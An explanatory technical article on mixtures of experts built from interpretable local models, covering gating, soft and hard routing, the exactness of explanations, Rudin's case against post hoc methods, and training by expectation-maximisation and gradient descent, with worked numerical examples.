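# Mixtures of experts with interpretable local models

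## What is a mixture of experts, and why make each expert simple?

A mixture of experts is a predictive model that combines several smaller models, called experts, each of which has to predict well for only part of the inputs. Another component, the gate, assigns each input to one expert or shares it among several. Computer scientists have worked on such mixtures since the late 1980s, and interpretability is one of their later uses. An expert can be simple enough for a person to read, such as a linear formula with a few terms or a shallow decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction). If every expert is this simple, a person may be able to follow every prediction, even on data that no single readable model would fit.

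House prices in an invented city with a river through it give a small example. In the old town on the west bank, age adds value, and a house costs 200 thousand euros plus 2 thousand for each year since its construction. The east bank has cheaply built estates that wear out, and a house there costs 400 thousand minus 2 thousand per year. Both banks have the same number of houses, with ages spread evenly between 0 and 100 years. The best single straight line through all the sales is flat at 300 thousand, with a coefficient of zero on age, because the two slopes cancel. For a ten-year-old house, it is 80 thousand too high in the west and 80 thousand too low in the east. A reader of the formula would also wrongly conclude that age has no bearing on price, when it affects prices on both banks. The two district formulas are exactly right and as easy to read as the single line, but they need a rule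 for choosing between them.

An analyst who knew about the river could write that rule by hand. When nobody knows the boundary in advance, a mixture of experts learns both the rule and the formulas from the same data.

### Experts, gate and regions

Write $x$ for the features of one input, with a constant 1 added so that a formula can have an intercept. Let $f_k(x)$ be the output of expert $k$ and $g_k(x)$ the weight that the gate gives to that expert. With $K$ experts, the mixture predicts

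$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, f_k(x),$$

where the weights are never negative and sum to one for each input. A linear gate gives each expert a score $v_k^\top x$, which is linear in the features, and usually turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$g_k(x) = \frac{\exp(v_k^\top x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(v_j^\top x)}.$$

Only differences between the scores matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. With two experts, the first weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the first score minus the second.

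Soft routing uses the weighted average as the prediction. Hard routing uses only the prediction of the expert with the largest weight. An expert's region is the set of inputs for which the gate gives it the largest weight. With a linear gate, the borders between regions are always flat, which means they are straight lines in two dimensions, planes in three, and hyperplanes in higher dimensions.

In the city example, suppose the west-bank expert's score exceeds the other expert's by 4 for every kilometre west of the river. Half a kilometre west, the difference is 2 and the west-bank expert gets a weight of about 0.88. For a ten-year-old house there, the two experts give 220 and 380 thousand. Hard routing yields 220, the correct price, while soft routing yields about 239. Two kilometres west, the two methods differ by less than 0.1 thousand. The gap near the river depends on how large the gate's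 weights are. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, worked this out for two experts. If the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ lie far apart, the blend becomes a sharp split and the mixture is piecewise linear. If they coincide, the output is the same fixed average of the two experts everywhere.

Hard routing makes a mixture easier to interpret. With soft routing, an extra year of age at that half-kilometre mark adds about 1.5 thousand to the predicted price, a figure that appears in neither expert's formula. But Jordan and Jacobs had a statistical reason to prefer soft splits. Dividing the data tends to lower a model's bias and raise its variance, because a slope estimated from a narrow band of inputs is less certain than one estimated from a wide band. Soft splits steady the estimate by including data from neighbouring regions. Designers of interpretable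 mixtures therefore have to decide how to handle the conflict between steadier estimates and easier interpretation.

### Reading a model instead of explaining it

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no all-purpose definition of a readable model exists, because what counts as readable depends on the field. For structured data, meaning tables whose columns are recognisable quantities, she names sparsity as a useful measure because people can handle only about seven things at once. Nobody can hold a linear formula with three hundred terms in mind. An expert's features also have to mean something, so a formula with three terms is no better if each term is an unlabelled output of some earlier network.

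A model of this kind is inherently interpretable because its own computation serves as the explanation. The alternative is to train a black box, a model too complex for a person to follow, and then apply a separate method that approximately explains its behaviour. SHAP, which credits each feature with a share of the prediction, is a common example of such a post hoc method. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that a post hoc explanation is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decision, whereas an inherently interpretable model provides an exact representation of its own logic.

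Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants the second kind of model wherever a prediction can endanger someone's liberty or health. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes of post hoc accounts. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same model, and the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is false, and the person affected cannot tell which. This argument proves only that an approximation errs somewhere, and the errors might be small. Her stronger objection is that an explanatory model can reproduce a black box's outputs almost perfectly and still rely on different features.

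Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. A public formula would settle the question. Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, over half of all forms will contain a mistake.

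Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. The result is striking but limited, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it. The relevant comparison here is with standard machine-learning methods, which she says do about as well as interpretable ones at predicting recidivism.

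Rudin argues that a simple model can probably match a complicated one in accuracy. Because data are finite, many quite different models may fit them about equally well. She calls the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best the Rashomon set, and if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and can require expertise that many organisations lack.

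### The price in accuracy

Rudin proposes a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule's effect depends on how often interpretable models match black boxes. Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models lose accuracy, calling the belief in a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand, more than fifteen years old at the time, that simple models often reach over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection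 of datasets. The remaining gap may still matter for some decisions.

Recent evidence is less favorable to simple models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 realistic tasks from 1,053 datasets and compared sixteen kinds of model on them. When several tuned versions of each model were combined, neural networks performed best on average, with boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) close behind and pretrained networks ahead on the smaller datasets. Linear regression was included only as a baseline. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque ensembles performed best but the loss in performance from using decision trees or decision lists was limited.

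Billa and colleagues help to explain why such results disagree. They ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with no black boxes for comparison. Methods that can fit nonlinear relationships did best when the target was a number, which suggests avoiding linear models on strongly nonlinear data. No stable ranking emerged when the target was a class. They also tried the traditional fix for a linear model that fits badly, adding squares and products of the features. This can improve the predictions, but it adds so many terms that the formula is no longer easy to read.

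A mixture of experts keeps each formula short by applying it to a narrower range of inputs, rather than lengthening one formula to cover them all. In Rudin's terms, the set of good models for a whole dataset may include no single short formula but still include a model made of a few short formulas and a rule for switching between them.

### From vowels to interpretable mixtures

Mixtures of experts are much older than their use for interpretability. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) used a set of expert networks and a gate with softmax outputs to prevent interference, the slow learning and poor generalisation that result when one network has to learn several different subtasks. Earlier versions had compared the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel the error left by the others, and many experts took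 part in every case. The 1991 paper changed the training error so that each expert had to produce the whole answer by itself, which made the experts compete for cases. This change also matters for interpretability, because an expert that only corrects the others has no meaning on its own.

They tested the idea on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two acoustic frequencies as inputs. Each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. Mixtures of four or eight experts classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, the same as conventional networks of similar size, after about half as many passes through the training data. Only two or three experts ended up active. One separated one pair of easily confused vowels, others separated the second pair, and the whole solution could be drawn as a few lines on a chart. The researchers' aims were speed and generalisation, and the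 readable chart was a by-product.

*Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) extended the scheme in the same year to regions nested inside regions. The hierarchical mixture that Jordan and Jacobs published in a journal in 1994 had all the parts of a readable mixture. It used generalised linear models (a linear formula, passed through a fixed curve where the target requires it) for both kinds of component and trained them with the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

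The best-known later mixtures of experts are inside large neural networks, including language models. Developers replaced layers of these networks with banks of experts to add capacity with little extra computation, because the gate activates only a few experts for each piece of text and the rest are not run. These experts are themselves large neural networks, and their outputs feed into further layers, so they are harder to interpret than the experts in the vowel model.

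In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022, reviewed version 2023), Ismail, Arik and colleagues distinguish their proposal from that work on capacity by using one mixture as the entire model. They assume that simple models cannot fit a complex distribution but can fit small subsets of it. On sales data from the Rossmann chain of shops, a single linear regression had a typical error of 1,499, against 458 for an ordinary neural network, so there was a real trade-off between interpretability and accuracy on this dataset. Mixtures made up entirely of interpretable experts had errors between the two. The experts can be linear models or trees, and the gate can be a linear model or a neural network. To resolve the conflict over routing, the gate assigns soft weights during training but selects only the most probable expert at prediction time.

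In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) complain that many modern mixtures are hard to understand. They offer one with the same linear softmax gate as in the 1990s but with experts of different types: shallow trees, linear classifiers and classifiers with curved boundaries. On eight real datasets, its accuracy was mostly close to that of a random forest, a large ensemble of trees, though it was well below it at telling mines from rocks by sonar (73 against 80 per cent). The model averages the class probabilities from all the experts, weighted by the gate, and only afterwards assigns the case to the expert with the largest weight.

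## What exactly is explained when a simple expert makes the prediction?

With hard routing, the predicted price of the ten-year-old house on the west bank is 220 thousand euros. A buyer could ask how the model computed that figure, why it used the west-bank expert, and what it would predict if the house were different. The expert started at 200 thousand and added 2 thousand for each of the ten years. The model used that expert because the house stands west of the river. If the house were ten years older, the model would predict 240 thousand, and if it were across the river, the model would predict 380 thousand.

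Ismail and colleagues call their explanations exact descriptions of how the model computes a prediction, which answers only the "how" question. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) distinguishes this from the "why" question, using an expert's coefficients to show how the model formed a prediction and the gate's coefficients to show why an input belongs to its region. The "what if" question matters most to people who want a different decision, such as a loan applicant who wonders whether a better credit score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a question about the model's outputs when one feature changes within a set distance of its current value.

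### Readable gates and neural gates

The gate determines which of these questions have exact answers. Ismail and colleagues call their mixture S-IME$_i$ when the gate is linear and S-IME$_d$ when it is a neural network. With linear experts, the "how" question has an exact answer in both versions, because multiplying the inputs by the expert's coefficients gives the model's output.

In S-IME$_i$, the "why" is also exact. A programmer could write the whole model as a switch statement, which tests a condition and runs the matching formula. The conditions compare linear scores, so a person can also work out by hand how changing an input would affect the prediction.

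S-IME$_d$ uses a network instead of the conditions to assign inputs to experts. The expert's formula still produces the number, but nobody can read why the network chose that expert. Ismail and colleagues suggest post hoc methods to estimate which features matter for the assignment, but this brings back the approximation that the simple experts were supposed to avoid. The formula can answer a "what if" question only if the network chooses the same expert for the changed input, and the only way to find out is to run the network on that input.

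A neural gate can make predictions much more accurate, but a reader cannot inspect how it assigns inputs to experts. On the Rossmann sales data, linear experts had a typical error of 1,299 with a linear gate and 671 with a neural one. The experts had the same form in both cases, so most of the improvement probably comes from better assignment.

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) rejects neural gates for this purpose. Its model has shallow trees as experts and a linear gate, which the user can restrict to two features so that the regions fit on a flat plot. The restriction is useful because a linear gate can be exact and still be unreadable. The Rossmann model had 20 experts and 30 features, so its linear gate had at least 600 coefficients, and fully explaining one choice would mean comparing the chosen expert with the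 other 19.

As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues keep a main model that assigns inputs by a procedure that is hard to read, and train a separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, to reproduce the assignments. Because this gate only imitates the routing, its explanation is post hoc and can be wrong. It recovered the regions almost perfectly on forest cover data, but on Californian house prices, where the model had 150 regions, it scored only 0.738 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a variant, the explanatory gate does the routing itself, so its coefficients are the actual reason for each assignment. Across six datasets, this change reduced performance by at most 1.6 per cent, which suggests that the post hoc step was often unnecessary.

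### A complete model of electricity use

Ismail and colleagues print one model that is small enough to check by hand. It forecasts electricity consumption with two linear experts. Write $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the consumption readings one, two and three steps back, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the recent errors of the two experts. The errors enter only the gate, which computes two scores:

$$s_1 = -0.05x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.90x_3 + 0.38e_1 - 0.06e_2$$

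$$s_2 = -0.03x_1 + 0.11x_2 + 0.08x_3 + 0.23e_1 + 0.05e_2$$

If $s_1$ is larger, expert 1 makes the forecast, and otherwise expert 2 does:

$$f_1 = -0.049x_1 - 0.29x_2 + 1.17x_3, \qquad f_2 = -0.081x_1 - 0.23x_2 + 1.13x_3.$$

Suppose all three readings are 1 and both errors are 0.1. The scores are 0.912 and 0.188, so expert 1 makes the forecast, which is 0.831. To see why the gate chose expert 1, subtract one score from the other:

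$$s_1 - s_2 = -0.02x_1 - 0.08x_2 + 0.82x_3 + 0.15e_1 - 0.11e_2.$$

Expert 1's score leads by 0.724, and nearly all of that lead comes from $x_3$. Reading $s_1$ alone would be misleading. Its coefficient on $x_2$ is positive, but a higher $x_2$ counts against expert 1 because it raises the competing expert's score by more. Cheng and colleagues therefore interpret gate coefficients only as contrasts between regions.

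The subtraction also shows that a larger recent error by either expert shifts the gate toward that expert, the reverse of what one would expect. The practical effect may be small, since two experts with such similar formulas will usually have similar errors, and the two terms then nearly cancel. Still, a user can spot the problem with one line of arithmetic, which would be impossible with a neural gate.

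Expert 2 would have forecast 0.819, about 1.5 per cent less than expert 1. For readings between 0 and 1, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.072. The choice of expert 1 can therefore be explained exactly, but it makes little difference to the forecast. For inputs like these, a single formula would do nearly as well and be easier to explain. Ismail and colleagues concede that a mixture may be harder to interpret than one model, because the reader has to follow a classification before reaching a formula. Their full-size electricity model had ten experts and used much longer histories as inputs. Despite its nine extra formulas and a gate, it was only modestly more accurate than a single linear regression, with a mean squared error of 0.158 against 0.167 for forecasts 24 hours ahead.

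The small model is useful for answering "what if" questions. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound for gates of this kind. They divide the winner's lead over its closest rival by the largest distance between the winner's vector of gate coefficients and any other expert's. A change to the inputs that is shorter than the result cannot alter the choice of expert. Here the bound is 0.724 divided by 0.845, or about 0.86. If only $x_3$ changes, it can fall from 1 to about 0.12 before expert 2 takes over, and until then every fall of 0.1 lowers the forecast by exactly 0.117. At the switch the forecast jumps by only about 0.02.

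These figures are for one time step with the errors held fixed. A different reading today would also change the errors the gate receives later, so finding its effect over a longer period requires rerunning the model.

### Why averaging the experts breaks the explanation

Soft routing makes all of this harder. Let each expert be linear with coefficients $w_k$. The slope of the weighted average $\hat{y} = \sum_k g_k f_k$ is then, by the product rule,

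$$\nabla \hat{y} = \sum_k g_k w_k + \sum_k f_k \nabla g_k.$$

The sum on the left is the average of the experts' coefficients, which a user would naturally quote as the explanation. The sum on the right appears because a change in the input also changes the weights. For a linear gate with a softmax, it equals $\sum_k g_k (f_k - \hat{y})\, v_k$, where $v_k$ holds the gate's coefficients for expert $k$. This is small where the experts agree or where one of them has nearly all the weight, and can be large elsewhere.

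Even in a model with one input, the averaged coefficient can have the wrong sign. Let the experts be $2x$ and $10 - x$, and let the weight on $2x$ be $1/(1+e^{-4(x-3)})$. At $x = 3$ the weights are equal, the experts give 6 and 7, and the prediction is 6.5. The averaged slope is $(2 - 1)/2 = +0.5$. But as $x$ rises, weight also moves to the expert $2x$ at a rate of 1 per unit of $x$. That expert's output is lower by 1, so the shift adds $-1$ to the slope, and the true slope is $-0.5$. A user who relied on the averaged coefficient would expect the prediction to rise between $x = 2.9$ and $x = 3.1$, but it falls from 6.58 to 6.48. The error is smaller further from the boundary between the experts. At $x = 4$ the averaged slope is 1.95 and the true slope is 2.09.

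A complete list of outputs and weights would still reproduce the prediction of 6.5 exactly, but the shorter explanation, which uses one set of coefficients to represent the model, fails.

The extra term disappears if the gate and the experts share no features. In the city example, the gate used only the distance from the river and the experts used only age, so the blended slope of 1.5 thousand euros per year was the model's true slope for age. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) makes the same distinction between varying-coefficient models, which are regressions where separate variables adjust the coefficients, and self-explaining neural networks, where the inputs adjust their own coefficients.

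*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) builds this separation into the model's design. In one task, the model classifies households as poor or not poor. A neural network processes a satellite image of the area and blends a small set of linear formulas into one, which the model applies to survey answers. For a given image, the blended formula is the exact rule that turns survey answers into a prediction. It doesn't explain how the network got from the image to the blend, so the reason for using that formula remains as obscure as in S-IME$_d$.

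When the gate and the experts use the same features, training can at least shrink the term that the gate adds to the model's slope. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) use a network to set the coefficients of a linear formula for each input. They point out that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any deep network, so they penalise the difference between the model's true slope and its stated coefficients. In a soft mixture of linear experts, that difference is exactly the gate's term. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses the same difference to measure how far a model is from being linear.

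On handwritten digits, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.11 per cent without the penalty to 98.7 per cent at its strongest setting. On recidivism and breast-cancer data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stable explanations and accuracy, although adding some penalty often improved accuracy as well as stability. A penalty only reduces the mismatch, however, and a user cannot tell from the coefficients how much remains at a particular input.

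Brüggenjürgen and colleagues avoid the issue by predicting with the highest-weighted tree alone, which they consider mostly a necessity for interpretability. Chatterjee and colleagues extended that design but average the experts' predictions, so the expert they name afterwards can disagree with the model. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and give class A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.375, so the model predicts class B, although the named expert predicts A. Chatterjee and colleagues' maps of the regions have a similar weakness, because they show each expert's class boundary where that expert has the most weight, but the averaged model's boundary may run somewhere else. Cheng and colleagues also average, but they sharpen the weights until one expert has nearly all of it for most inputs, so the named expert approximates the model much better.

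### What happens at a boundary

With hard routing, the one-input model would use $10 - x$ below 3 and $2x$ above. At $x = 2.9$ it predicts 7.1. The same formula would give 6.9 at $x = 3.1$, a fall of 0.2, but the model has switched to $2x$ by then and predicts 6.2, a fall of 0.9.

Hard routing concentrates the gate's effect at the boundary but does not remove it. Making the soft gate steeper shows this. If the 4 in the weight becomes 40, the averaged slope at $x = 3$ is still $+0.5$, but the true slope is $-9.5$. In the limit, the prediction jumps at $x = 3$. There would be no jump if the switch came at $x = 10/3$, where the two formulas agree, but hard routing does not ensure that the boundary falls at such a point.

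Inside a region, the local formula is exact for changes of any size. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2.9$, each extra unit lowers the prediction by exactly 1. The slope of a black box at one point is not guaranteed to hold for larger changes. With a linear gate, the regions are also convex, meaning that if two inputs lie in the same region, so does every input on the straight line between them. A neural gate can produce scattered regions, so a user who finds that two inputs share a formula cannot assume that it applies in between.

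When a change crosses a boundary between regions, the old formula no longer applies. The user needs the formula for the new region, and a readable gate lets them see where that region begins. For example, a loan applicant might be told that each extra thousand in income adds two points to their score. That accurately explains the original prediction, but it is bad advice if earning ten thousand more moves them into another region where their score is lower.

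Post hoc methods do worse on such questions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich models, including ordinary neural networks, methods with this property and one other cannot in general do better than random guessing at determining whether raising a feature raises the output.

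The hard-routed example shows that a contribution can satisfy completeness and still have the opposite sign to the local slope. At $x = 2$ the prediction is 8. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its contribution to equal the whole difference between this prediction and the baseline prediction. The contribution is $+1$ if the baseline is $x = 3.5$, where the model predicts 7, and $-2$ if the baseline is $x = 5$, where it predicts 10. The local slope is $-1$ for any baseline, so a user who took the contribution of $+1$ as a sign to increase $x$ would lower the prediction.

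Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again on changed inputs, except when the model is linear or the changes are infinitesimally small. A hard-routed mixture of linear experts is linear throughout each region, so the exception for linear models covers changes of any size that stay within one region. For other changes their advice still holds, because the gate has to be run on the changed input to find which expert's formula applies.

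### When the gate does the predicting

An exact formula can also explain almost nothing about the prediction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe how this happens in their networks. If the context predicts the outcome well and the network processing it is powerful, the model may learn two formulas, one that always yields "poor" and one that always yields "not poor", and use the satellite image to pick the right one. Each formula would correctly describe the last step in the computation, but the survey answers would hardly affect the result, and a reader who studied their coefficients would learn nothing about how the model tells households apart.

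In one experiment on artificial data, the context alone separated two classes. Ordinary training produced two formulas that each served a single class, so the network's choice of formula gave away the answer. A term added to the training objective discourages this by rewarding uncertainty about the outcome when only the chosen formula is known. With this term, each formula separated the two classes within its own contexts.

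A simple way to test whether the experts in an existing mixture matter is to replace each one with a constant and measure how much performance falls. Cheng and colleagues did this, using the average outcome in each region for regression and the class frequencies for classification. Performance fell on all six of their datasets, so the experts contributed something beyond the assignment of inputs to regions. The test is worth running on any mixture with a powerful gate, because *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that building explicit contributions into a network does not guarantee that they mean anything in the field where it is applied.

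### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The "how", "why" and "what if" answers describe only the model, even when they are all exact. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore interpret linear coefficients as associations between variables. Determining whether the coefficients are stable enough to reflect a real pattern is a separate problem, and determining whether the associations are causal is another.

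In a user study of the Rossmann data, Ismail and colleagues showed participants one set of weights with 1.18 for the number of customers and 0.07 for a promotion. Read as an expert's coefficients, these weights give exactly how much predicted sales change when someone edits the inputs. But a promotion may work by bringing in customers, in which case most of its effect is counted in the customer coefficient. Editing only the promotion input misses that effect because it keeps the number of customers fixed, so a shop manager might wrongly conclude from the 0.07 that promotions barely matter.

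## How are the gate and the experts trained?

An analyst who knew where the river runs could sort the house sales by bank and fit one line to each group, and one who knew the two price formulas could find the boundary by checking which formula matches each sale. A training algorithm starts with neither the boundary nor the formulas. The regions depend on the experts, because a house belongs with whichever formula predicts its price well, but the experts also depend on the regions, because each formula is fitted to the houses assigned to it. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" dilemma. The usual solution is to guess both and then use each to improve the other.

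### Expectation-maximisation

The classic method treats the expert behind each training example as a missing piece of data. Suppose the gate picks expert $k$ with probability $g_k(x)$, and the expert then produces the outcome $y$ with density $p_k(y \mid x)$. For a linear expert, this is usually a bell curve centred on the prediction $f_k(x)$. Training looks for the gate and experts that make the observed outcomes most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

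$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_i)\, p_k(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The sum inside the logarithm prevents the parameters of the gate and the experts from being optimised separately. If the analyst knew which expert produced each example, the logarithm would apply to a single product and split into one part for the gate and one for the expert. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets the same split by using the probability that each expert produced each example.

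The expectation step computes them with Bayes' rule. The responsibility of expert $k$ for example $i$ is

$$r_{ik} = \frac{g_k(x_i)\, p_k(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j} g_j(x_i)\, p_j(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The gate's weight is the probability it assigns to an expert before the outcome is known. The density then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the expert's prediction fits the outcome.

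The maximisation step holds the responsibilities fixed and maximises

$$Q = \sum_{i,k} r_{ik} \log g_k(x_i) + \sum_{i,k} r_{ik} \log p_k(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The left sum involves only the gate and the right sum only the experts, so the algorithm can solve for them separately. It fits linear expert $k$ by weighted least squares, giving example $i$ weight $r_{ik}$. It fits the gate by logistic regression, with the responsibilities as targets instead of definite labels. The logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but every local optimum is also a global one, so a standard solver can handle it.

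No round can lower the likelihood. For any responsibilities,

$$\ell \;\ge\; \sum_{i,k} r_{ik} \log \frac{g_k(x_i)\, p_k(y_i \mid x_i)}{r_{ik}},$$

and the two sides are equal when the responsibilities come from Bayes' rule at the current parameters. The maximisation step raises the right-hand side, and the likelihood has to rise at least as much.

### One round by hand

In a small example, four points lie on a V, with inputs $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$ and outcomes 2, 1, 1 and 2. Each expert is a line through the origin. Expert 1 starts with a slope of $-0.5$ and expert 2 with $+0.5$, the gate gives both a weight of one half everywhere, and the bell curves have variance 1.

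At $x=-1$, expert 1 predicts 0.5 and misses by 0.5, while expert 2 predicts $-0.5$ and misses by 1.5. Their densities are proportional to $e^{-0.125}=0.882$ and $e^{-1.125}=0.325$, so expert 1's responsibility is $0.882/(0.882+0.325)=0.731$. The other points work the same way.

| Input | Outcome | Miss, expert 1 | Miss, expert 2 | Responsibility of expert 1 | New gate weight of expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
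| −2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.982 | 0.945 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.055 |

The weighted refit gives expert 1 a slope of

$$\frac{\sum_i r_{i1} x_i y_i}{\sum_i r_{i1} x_i^2} = \frac{-4.318}{5} = -0.864,$$

and by symmetry expert 2 gets $+0.864$. The logistic regression for the gate puts expert 1 ahead by 1.42 for every unit that $x$ lies to the left of zero. The new weights do not match the responsibilities exactly because one linear score has to serve all four points. The log-likelihood rises by 2.80, and a second round brings the slopes to $-0.983$ and $+0.983$, close to the true values of $-1$ and $+1$.

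The starting values matter. If both experts start with a slope of zero, they fit every point equally well, so all responsibilities are one half, both refits return a slope of zero, and EM never separates them. In this case, a tiny initial difference between the experts is enough to avoid this, because each round more than triples the difference at first.

### Gradient descent and the extra loss terms

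When the gate is a neural network, the maximisation step has no quick solution, and developers usually train all the parts together by gradient descent. *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) shows that the likelihood and EM's objective $Q$ have the same gradient at the current parameters. A gradient step therefore weights each expert's correction by its responsibility, as EM does, but it moves the parameters only a short way, while EM solves the whole maximisation step.

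Fruytier and colleagues compared the methods on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, after inverting the brightness of a random half of the pictures. A single logistic classifier was 83.2 per cent accurate on the original pictures but only 10.2 per cent accurate on the altered set, about the same as guessing. On the altered set, two logistic experts with a linear gate reached 78.5 per cent after 100 iterations of EM and 62.4 per cent after 100 iterations of gradient descent. This comparison favours EM, because each of its iterations contained several gradient steps.

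Ismail and colleagues use gradient descent and minimise a sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}.$$

The prediction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the negative log-likelihood from above, with variance 1. The other terms encourage a useful division of labour.

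The term for expert use is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-U_k} - e^{-1}$, up to a tuning constant that Ismail and colleagues set to 1, where $U_k$ is the average gate weight of expert $k$. They wanted every expert to be used without forcing equal shares. With two experts, the term equals 0.239 for an even split, 0.266 for an 80:20 split and 0.316 when one expert gets everything, so it still mildly favours equal shares.

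The diversity term rewards experts for giving different outputs. It compares the directions of two experts' output vectors, and also rewards each expert for keeping its output similar when noise is added to the input. The smoothness term applies only to data ordered in time and penalises changes in the gate's weights from one step to the next. The last term trains an additional output of the gate to predict the outcome directly. This output is not used after training, but it provides an additional training signal for the gate's internal features.

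After this joint training converges, Ismail and colleagues freeze the experts and retrain the gate on the prediction term alone. Some theory supports this order. *Breaking the gridlock in Mixture-of-Experts* (2018) proves that, if the noise is low and the experts are already approximately right, EM finds a nearly correct gate from any starting point.

They measured what each part contributes by removing the parts one at a time on the Rossmann sales data. The figures are typical errors in predicted sales.

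| Training | Linear gate | Neural gate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 1298.57 | 671.46 |
| Without the expert-use term | 1369.54 | 710.61 |
| Without the smoothness term | 1481.87 | 844.15 |
| Without the gate-accuracy term | 1342.89 | 701.50 |
| Without past errors as gate inputs | 1338.57 | 745.23 |
| Without freezing and retraining | 1315.70 | 760.25 |

Removing any part of the method made the model worse, but most of the differences are small compared with the noise. The complete method's results have a spread of about 97 with the linear gate and 94 with the neural gate, and only removing the smoothness term made a larger difference. Retraining seems to matter more for the neural gate (a difference of 89) than for the linear one (17), perhaps because a network has more to gain from further fitting, but both differences are smaller than the spread.

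The table has no row for diversity because that term had a weight of zero on Rossmann. Its weight was also zero on the electricity data and on two of the four datasets without a time component. On a series of transformer temperatures, it reduced the error from 0.055 to 0.047 at the longest forecast horizon. Ismail and colleagues observe that the term helps more when the output is a series of forecasts. This is probably partly because the term compares the directions of outputs, and two single sales forecasts always point in the same direction, since both are positive numbers. The diversity term is therefore an option for some datasets, and a published mixture may not have used it.

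### When experts stop learning

A mixture can collapse through a feedback loop, so that the gate sends almost everything to a few experts and the rest never become useful. In likelihood training, the gradient for an expert's gate score on one example is its responsibility minus its current weight. Suppose an expert has a weight of 0.001 on an example but fits the outcome twice as well as its competitor. Its responsibility is only about 0.002, so the gradient is about 0.001. The correction to the expert's formula is also multiplied by 0.002. The better expert therefore barely changes, while its competitor receives nearly the full correction and improves.

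*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) calculates how long recovery takes in a related model trained on squared error. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the neglected expert's starting weight. An expert that starts at 0.1 per cent therefore takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1 per cent. Collapse under a softmax gate may be temporary in theory but last longer than any realistic training run.

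Xu and colleagues also point out that the total workload can be balanced across experts even when the gate's weights are strongly concentrated on individual inputs. This concentration is desirable in an interpretable mixture with hard routing, because it brings the soft mixture close to the single expert that will make the prediction. An expert that serves hardly any inputs is the warning sign.

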